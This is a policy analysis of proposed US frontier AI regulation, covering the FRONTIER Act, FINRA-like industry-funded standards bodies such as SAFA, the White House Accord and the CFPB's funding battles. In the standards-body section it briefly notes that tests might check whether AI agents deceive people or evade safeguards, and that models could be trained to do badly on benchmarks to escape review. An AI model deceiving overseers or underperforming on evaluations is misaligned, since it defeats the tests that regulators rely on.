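The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a power close to withdrawing a licence. The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

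The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 more days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

Courts could not review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 10 might wait until day 40 for a decision before it could go to court. A shutdown as short as Fable 5's 19 days could begin and end without a judge considering whether the secretary had enough evidence. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse and never issued a final one, the developer might never get that review.

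Even so, the procedure is much better than Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic. An order under the bill would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy within three days and prove at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order.

An order would also bind anyone who took over the developer's business, and would normally cover modified versions of the model. If a bankrupt developer sold a suspended model, the buyer couldn't simply switch it back on. The bill's ordinary duties, however, seem not to cover a company that has only bought a frontier model, which is the same gap as in New York's law.

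The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary chose to do nothing, no other agency could use its own powers to stop a dangerous model on those grounds. The rule should prevent another improvised shutdown, but officials could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. Lutnick used export control law, and a future secretary might say that the concern was foreign intelligence services. A court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

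### Who may override the states

Congress and the White House had been trying to limit state AI laws for more than a year before the bill appeared. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some conflicting state rules. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

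A statute would have a much firmer legal basis. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws aimed at the development of AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states responded by warning that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date. States couldn't "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and apply general laws. King describes the clause as covering new state rules, but Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The word "new" could lead to a lot of litigation.

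The timing is a more serious problem, because the clause has no starting date and would apparently take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the incident reporting system could take 180 days to set up, so New York's office could lose most of its duties before the federal one opened. If a court later struck down the federal duties, the ban on state laws might survive.

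Trahan has since moved towards giving states more room. On November 19, her office outlined a version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Deciding which laws qualify would be difficult. New York's reporting rule is weaker than the federal one on stolen weights, but the state's office can add requirements by regulation and charge developers for its whole budget. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

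Industry wants a single rulebook. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called for a harmonized national approach at a debate on December 1 and said that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. That is a poor argument against rules that apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which small businesses are unlikely to build. His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

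At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks but objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to a ban with no end date. Butler thought Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own.

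### After the November elections

In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to Trahan's office (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The House hadn't voted on the FRONTIER Act by the start of December. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

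Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Citing Politico, they also report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her changes would weaken preemption, require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

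Voters' concern about AI should help these plans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of respondents rated AI and data centers as crucial or major in deciding how to vote. The law firm expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain.

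Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 Republicans in the House. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in February it helped stop Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah, which had the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Floor preemption would make the bill more attractive to the states and Democrats, but it would remove much of what the industry and the White House wanted from a federal law.

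Trahan hadn't released the full text of her new version by the end of November. The changes Politico described would give the Under Secretary more reports but don't include a budget.

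## Industry-funded regulation: FINRA and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act would depend on private verifiers but give the official who supervises them almost no money. The American brokerage industry, by contrast, has for decades paid for a private regulator that a federal agency oversees. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies supported copying this arrangement.

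### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit body. FINRA also licenses individual brokers, watches markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Congress first let brokers police themselves through a registered association in 1938. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when that association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

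With narrow exceptions, a firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities for the public, so a broker that resigns has to give up most of its business. FINRA can still bring charges against a former member for two years after it leaves.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, supervises FINRA. Most new FINRA rules need the SEC's approval. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

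FINRA charges each firm according to its revenue, the number of brokers it employs and its sales of securities. These and other fees support a budget of well over $1 billion a year, more than a hundred times CAISI's appropriation. Fines have recently made up less than a tenth of FINRA's income. FINRA spends them on one-off projects rather than staff pay, which reduces the temptation to fine firms to raise money.

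FINRA's funding is protected because Congress doesn't vote on it. Its income still depends on the markets, because brokers earn less in a slump and pay lower fees just when more of them are in trouble. FINRA has a reserve for such years, built largely from the sale of Nasdaq, and has used it to cover deficits. New York's office for frontier AI has no such reserve.

Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy still describe a lasting concern about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest of their own and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations).

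FINRA has missed serious frauds. Its own review in 2009 found that examiners had overlooked warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment scheme. But the SEC, a government agency, had missed the warnings too, so the case is weak evidence on whether industry funding was to blame.

Brokers also pay into a separate fund, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation. When a broker collapses, the fund replaces customers' missing cash and securities, up to $500,000 per customer. None of the AI plans modelled on FINRA has included anything similar.

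### A broker's challenge in court

Expulsion is FINRA's harshest penalty. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, expelled after finding that it had misused customers' money. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of ignoring an order to stop and opened a fast-track case that could have led to its immediate expulsion. Alpine sued in federal court, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power even though it was a private body and no government official had appointed its leaders.

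The case, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, concerned an old constitutional principle that Congress can't give government power to a private body unless a public agency supervises how the body uses it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court found that Alpine would probably win on this point, because expulsion could destroy the business before anyone in government had looked at the case. It otherwise let FINRA's proceedings continue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the ruling in place and Alpine's broader claims with the trial court.

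The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion, but a private body with legal power to keep a model off the American market could do similar damage to a developer that depends on one model. A federal agency would probably have to review any decision to exclude a model before it took effect, and would need staff who understood the tests. A purely voluntary body avoids the constitutional problem because it has no government power.

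### A FINRA for AI models

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. The paper proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body under federal oversight. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. It could also test whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. The industry would provide most of the money, because testers would need high salaries and a great deal of computing.

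Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body working within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

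The plan would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This would catch small but capable models that computing thresholds can miss. But a developer could avoid review by training its model to do badly on the benchmarks. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which may be enough to prevent this while the scheme is voluntary. Prestige would be a less reliable deterrent once a failed test could stop a frontier model's release.

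The compulsory stage also depends on someone deciding that the tests work. Nguyen and colleagues think there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate for one version means little when the model keeps changing. They would certify a developer's processes and monitoring instead, and treat early results as provisional. They also point out that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, so they want rules for handling classified findings in place before there are any.

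Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version for the White House, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would have created an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, with financial firms and AI companies helping to set the standards. Banks had reason to take part because they feared AI-assisted cyberattacks. Bloomberg's sources left open what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do. The SEC can check FINRA's work because it knows about brokers, but it has no comparable experience with AI models, so it couldn't easily have told whether the new regulator's tests were any good.

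The administration drafted an executive order but let it stall. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support among officials. 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, also mentions public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

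### A standards body without the government

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

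SAFA's planned work is mostly about standards. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. 李 reports that some members wanted it to add to CAISI's testing because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

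The names under discussion show how few people are qualified. The group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for senior posts. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He may well be the best person for the job, but he would be helping set standards for a company whose foundation he helps run. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

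Without a law behind it, SAFA could punish members only in ways they had agreed to, such as publishing a failure or expelling the company. Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because they can't do business without membership, but an AI developer could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an older safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

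### The White House Accord

Trump got six companies to sign a different agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. The accord has no legal force, though its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

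Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team, then an outside auditor, check that the monitoring works. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must see that problems get fixed. The companies didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

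The companies met the administration's task force again on December 3 and agreed to a timetable. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by December 31, 2026, each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" and announce how it plans to introduce its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

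The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will check them against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also have no deadline for an auditor to finish anything. SAFA, which is supposed to accredit auditors, may not exist by December 31. According to a Brazilian report, TNOnline's *EUA*, the companies agreed in the statement to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards.

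The promises may have more legal effect than their wording suggests. US consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't carry it out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

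| Scheme | What it checks | Who takes part | Who pays | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers' conduct and finances | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Members, through fees | Only by giving up that business |
| Hassabis's body | Dangerous abilities and deception in models | Developers whose models score above a threshold | Mostly industry | At first, yes; later, only by leaving the US market |
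| Treasury plan | Not settled | Leading AI developers | Not settled | Not settled |
| SAFA | Incident reports, auditors and perhaps models | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first; terms for others undecided | Not announced | Apparently, yes |
| White House Accord | Each company's own controls | The six signatories | Each company hires its own auditor | Yes |

### Whose money

Industry funding has practical advantages. FINRA doesn't stop work when Congress fails to pass a budget, and it can pay more than the civil service does. CAISI, which depends on Congress, has had a flat budget. Companies could also set up a body much faster than a legislature could, and they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models.

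Nguyen and colleagues compare a testing body that AI companies pay for with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. If one agency is strict, the company can go to another, so agencies have a reason to be generous. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

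The comparison with rating agencies fits the accord's auditors much better than it fits FINRA. The company being audited chooses its auditor and can replace it, whereas a broker can't choose a gentler regulator than FINRA and has to pay even if it dislikes the result. In a single compulsory body for AI, the danger would come more from the small number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could do it much harm by complaining. Five developers would probably know the head of the body personally, and they would be the most likely next employers of its staff.

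Nguyen and colleagues propose using only "neutral, non-industry money" to fund decisions about what counts as safe and tested. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the tests. The companies would commit money and access to their models as a package for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

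The split works financially because writing standards costs far less than computing. If 50 experts could write them for $400,000 a year each, neutral sources would have to provide $20 million a year, while the companies paid for the computing. But $20 million is still twice what Congress gives CAISI. A charitable foundation could provide it, although many potential major donors own shares in AI companies. If Congress provided it, the most important part of the work would again depend on a yearly vote.

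A developer's multiyear commitment to pay for testing would also be weakest when the developer was failing. Under US law, a bankrupt company can abandon many of its contracts with a court's permission, leaving the other party to claim damages along with the other creditors. The testing agreement could be one of those contracts. Companies could avoid part of the problem by paying several years' money into a trust in advance, which would keep the testers employed even if they had to fight for access to the models.

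### Competing private regulators

Before Hassabis published his plan, Dean Ball's paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a different remedy for the weaknesses of a single regulator. The government would license several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several approaches should run at once because nobody yet knows which is best.

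The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble these bodies, but the largest developers would have to hire one. Competition among private regulators brings back the rating agencies' problem, because developers can choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the private bodies. As with the FRONTIER Act, that oversight needs expert staff, and private governance was meant to get around the government's shortage of them.

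The reward for joining would also shrink as a developer ran out of money. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $10 billion lawsuit over misuse of its models. Protection from that lawsuit is worth about $100 million a year, so the developer will join if meeting the standard costs $60 million a year. If the developer has only $2 billion left, it can't lose more than that, and protection is worth only $20 million a year. It would then save money by leaving, at the same time as it was cutting staff, including the people who guard its models.

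### Rivals inside and outside

Meta does not want a government or private regulator. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This is consistent with his signing the White House Accord, which has every company police itself.

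He has some reason to be wary, because the standards body's founders would be three of Meta's main competitors, and they would choose the benchmarks that determine whose models need a review. But leaving each company responsible works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside SAFA's first round of evaluations, though the standards might cover them later. 李 reports that people in the industry worried such developers would have little say in rules that could become a condition of entering the market. Ferguson has similarly warned companies against using safety fears to win regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat".

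A compulsory test could unintentionally shut out rivals. If testing costs $20 million for any model, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $200 million. Charging by revenue, as FINRA partly does, would fix that. Open models are a harder problem, because users can remove their safeguards after downloading them. If the tests require safeguards that users can't remove, every open model above the threshold would fail. Hassabis would exempt weaker models and give open-source developers seats on the board. Nguyen and colleagues would add seats for allied governments and public interest groups, partly because other countries may not accept standards from an American industry body.

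The companies also have a legal reason to want the government involved. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Ball notes that even sharing safety information directly can be risky. Courts have largely shielded FINRA's rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. SAFA would have no supervisor, so a slowdown it organised would be much easier to attack in court. Its members could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether the department would sue, but the answer wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

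## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: protected funding under political attack

FINRA raises its own money instead of asking Congress for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US government's best-known attempt to give a public agency similar freedom, but since February 2025 the bureau's own leaders have tried to avoid using that freedom.

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Several agencies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, often while also being responsible for keeping banks solvent. The act gave that job to a single agency that dealt only with consumer finance, but its mandate covers more than protecting consumers. The CFPB's *Annual Performance Report FY25* lists objectives that include protecting people from abusive practices, removing "unduly burdensome regulations" and helping markets to "facilitate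 access and innovation". A director who wanted to cut rules could therefore cite the statute in support.

Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must transfer it, up to a yearly cap. The companies the bureau regulates pay nothing towards it. Dodd-Frank set the cap at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of $4.98 billion, or $598 million, and tied yearly increases to an index of public employees' pay. By fiscal 2025 the cap had reached $823 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). The bureau can keep what it doesn't spend, and the congressional appropriations committees cannot review the transfers. In New York, frontier developers will pay for their regulator, but the legislature still has to release the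 money.

Funding the bureau through the Federal Reserve costs the public the same as an ordinary appropriation, because the Federal Reserve normally hands its profits to the Treasury. But if Congress does nothing, an agency that depends on a yearly vote loses its money, while the bureau keeps its funding until opponents pass a law to take it away.

A payday lenders' trade group argued that the bureau's funding broke the constitutional rule that federal money can be spent only under an appropriation made by law, and a federal appeals court agreed. In May 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7 to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a particular source for particular purposes. Nothing in the Constitution requires Congress to vote on an appropriation every year.

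### The stop-work order and the dismissals

President Trump fired the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025 and made Russell Vought acting director. Vought also ran the White House budget office and had helped design Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that called on Congress to abolish the bureau. He told the staff to stop working. Lisa Rosenthal, a lawyer who had spent 13 years at the bureau, recalled that employees weren't on leave but were "just sitting at home, staring at our computer screens", according to KIOS's *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency* (2026).

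The employees' union sued, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the administration not to dismantle the bureau while the case continued. In April an appeals panel loosened her order. Within about a week the administration sent dismissal notices to about 1,400 employees, which would have left about 200. Jackson blocked the notices the next day. That August, as Law & Crime reported, the panel voted 2–1 to lift her order because it thought she had no jurisdiction. The full appeals court later vacated the panel's decision, so the mass dismissals never took effect.

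In March 2026 the administration proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 staff to 556. In June the full D.C. Circuit refused to let the cut proceed immediately and asked Jackson to reconsider her order in light of the new plan, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026).

### A director who wouldn't ask for the money

Chopra had already drawn $494 million for the first half of fiscal 2025. In a letter on February 8, 2025, Vought requested no more money, calling the bureau's reserves "excessive". Mick Mulvaney had done the same on a smaller scale in 2018, when he skipped one quarter's request and spent reserves instead. Like Vought, he ran the bureau and the White House budget office at the same time.

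Congress then cut the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in the budget law of July 2025. It left the rest of the formula alone, so the limit for fiscal 2025 fell by 46 percent, from $823 million to $446 million. The Senate Banking Committee had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this broke the rules for budget bills, which can pass with a simple majority.

In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion under which the bureau would get no funding. Dodd-Frank funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The office read this as profit after interest costs, and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022 because it paid banks more interest on their deposits than it earned on its bonds. In a hypothetical year when the Federal Reserve collects $160 billion in interest and pays out $170 billion,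 it has no earnings on the office's reading, so the bureau gets nothing. If "earnings" means revenue, the bureau can draw its funding from a pool of $160 billion, more than 300 times its cap.

Jackson ruled on December 30 that "earnings" meant revenue, and ten days later, after eleven months without a request, Vought asked for $145 million. The bureau had been on course to run out of money early in 2026. Judges in California and Oregon reached the same conclusion as Jackson in March and September 2026. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) reports that the Oregon judge, Ann Aiken, noticed that the Justice Department had deducted interest but no other expenses. She also thought that the department's reading would make the bureau's income depend on interest rates, which Congress is unlikely to have wanted. Accounts differ on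 whether the bureau is still contesting the rulings. The MortgagePoint's *CFPB Plans Return-to-Office Recall as Legal and Funding Battles Intensify* (2026) reported an appeal against the California ruling in May, but National Law Review wrote after the Oregon ruling that the bureau hadn't appealed any of the three.

The courts could make Vought request funding, but they left the amount largely to him. He requested $75.8 million in March and $51.7 million in July. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (Vought, 2026), he told the Federal Reserve's chairman that even the July sum was more than he believed the bureau needed, and that he was requesting it only to comply with Jackson's order.

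| Fiscal year | Cap | Money requested | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $785m | $729m | 1,758 |
| 2025 | $823m, cut to $446m | $494m, all before the cut | 1,421 |
| 2026 | about $467m | $272.5m | 1,174 in March |

In 2026 the bureau drew about 58 percent of what the reduced cap allowed. Congress reduced the bureau's budget that year by more than Vought did. The cap would have been about $862 million at the old 12 percent, so Congress removed about $395 million, and Vought left almost $195 million of the rest unclaimed.

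### The bureau in late 2026

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that the bureau's staff fell by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. GAO describes the pending plan, which is still in litigation, as a 67 percent cut. This appears to be the plan to keep 556 people, with the cut measured from early 2025 staffing.

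The bureau has started one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. It closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It also ended 16 existing orders against companies in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). The bureau says it is reducing the burden of regulation and staying within its legal authority. Some of the closed cases may have been weak, and any new director drops some of a predecessor's work. But the auditors couldn't test the bureau's explanation because it didn't answer their questions about its supervision.

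Vought left on August 1, 2026, and another acting director, Mark Paoletta, replaced him. In September a Senate committee approved Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for the permanent job, by 13 votes to 11, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026), but at the start of December the bureau still had no confirmed director. Dodd-Frank requires Senate confirmation for a five-year term, but Vought ran the bureau for almost 18 months as acting director without it.

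### Who can dismiss a regulator

Dodd-Frank originally let a president dismiss the bureau's director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck that protection down because it gave one person too much executive power outside the president's control. That left Trump free to replace Chopra with an opponent of the bureau, which led to the rest of the crisis.

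Agencies led by several members seemed safer, because in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without cause. Congress copied the arrangement in dozens of other agencies. In 2025 Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without giving any such cause. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who wields it. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887.

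The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve System, but the exception does not protect its director. The ruling in *Slaughter* covers only the FTC, but its logic probably reaches any commission that issues binding rules or sues companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. That would weaken any challenge by the NRC commissioner whom Trump fired in 2025.

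The Court left open how far Congress can protect officials from removal when a department head appoints them, as the commerce secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. It also described executive power as carrying out a law "against private parties". A body that only tested AI models and published the results might fall outside that description, so Congress could still protect its director. Congress almost certainly couldn't protect the director of a body that could order a developer to withdraw a model. If so, lawmakers have to choose between a testing body with a protected director and a regulator with enforcement powers, or set up both.

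Congress can still require a quorum, a minimum number of members, before a commission acts, which would stop a president from running it with one loyal member. That would suit people who worry about a regulator doing too much. But it would be a poor safeguard for a safety regulator, because a president who wanted it idle could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum.

### An accounting regulator in the same budget bill

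The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has a different source of money, faced a similar attack. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An assessment, paid mainly by public companies in proportion to their market value, covers most of its costs. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 Republicans tried to end the assessment and move the board's work into the SEC, using the same budget bill that cut the CFPB's funding cap. The parliamentarian ruled that this clause, too, broke the Senate's rules for budget bills, and the board survived. But the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, then asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left in July. The assessment hadn't protected the board from either move.

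### How long agencies last

Agencies are less permanent than the people who set them up tend to assume. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 percent of agencies created since 1946 had gone by the end of 1997. In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman had found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. But his sample missed many agencies that had closed early, because it started with organisations that had already survived to 1923, many of them inside long-established departments. Lewis also counted some agencies whose work continued elsewhere after a reorganisation, as the Atomic Energy Commission's did.

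Lewis found that political turnover was a major cause of these terminations. Agencies lasted longer when their design limited the president's control, for instance by placing them outside the cabinet departments, having a commission instead of a single head, setting fixed terms, or dividing seats between the parties. In separate work, Lewis and William Howell found that agencies created by presidents and their officials were less likely to have these features than agencies created by Congress. CAISI, which a commerce secretary set up, has none of them.

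These results are correlations, and Congress may give the most insulation to agencies that already have broad support. They also come from a period when *Humphrey's Executor* was good law, so fixed terms probably protect less now. Lewis measured whether an agency still existed, so the CFPB counts as a success, though it dropped more than half of its existing enforcement cases and started one new case over the same period.

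### The case for a yearly vote

Critics object that protected funding is outside democratic control. Rules about mortgages and payday loans involve political choices, and a yearly budget lets members of Congress reward, restrict or forbid particular activities. Vought told a House panel in July 2026 that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form" and urged members to rein in its funding, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. In September the House Financial Services Committee voted 28–21 for a bill that would make the bureau depend on annual appropriations. The Democratic victories in November make the bill unlikely to become law soon.

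The critics are right that Congress gave up a useful form of control, though it kept a cruder one, the power to cut the bureau's funding cap, which it used in 2025 to lower the cap by 46 percent. Their argument also applies to Vought, because without an annual budget the bureau's spending depended almost entirely on him, and members of Congress who wanted it to keep working had no spending bill they could use to support it. If Congress had appropriated $450 million, a 1974 law against withholding appropriated money would at least have given those members grounds to object, although the Trump administration disputes how far that law binds a president. But the majority that cut the cap could also have voted the bureau a far smaller budget, or none. Protected funding probably left the bureau with more money than a yearly vote would have.

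### Which protections held

The statute was the strongest protection. Its opponents controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress but did not repeal it, and the words "shall transfer" created a duty that judges could enforce. The courts also protected the bureau, though slowly and with a serious lapse in August 2025. Together, the statute and the courts preserved the bureau and a minimum income for it, but they could not make it investigate anyone, and a judge is unlikely to order an agency to open a particular case.

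The protections that failed depended on the director. Congress could partly fix this by having the Federal Reserve transfer a fixed sum every quarter without waiting for a request. In fiscal 2026, that would have brought in up to $467 million instead of $272.5 million. An unwilling director could still leave the money unspent, but it would be available to a successor, who would also have a better chance of keeping experienced staff.

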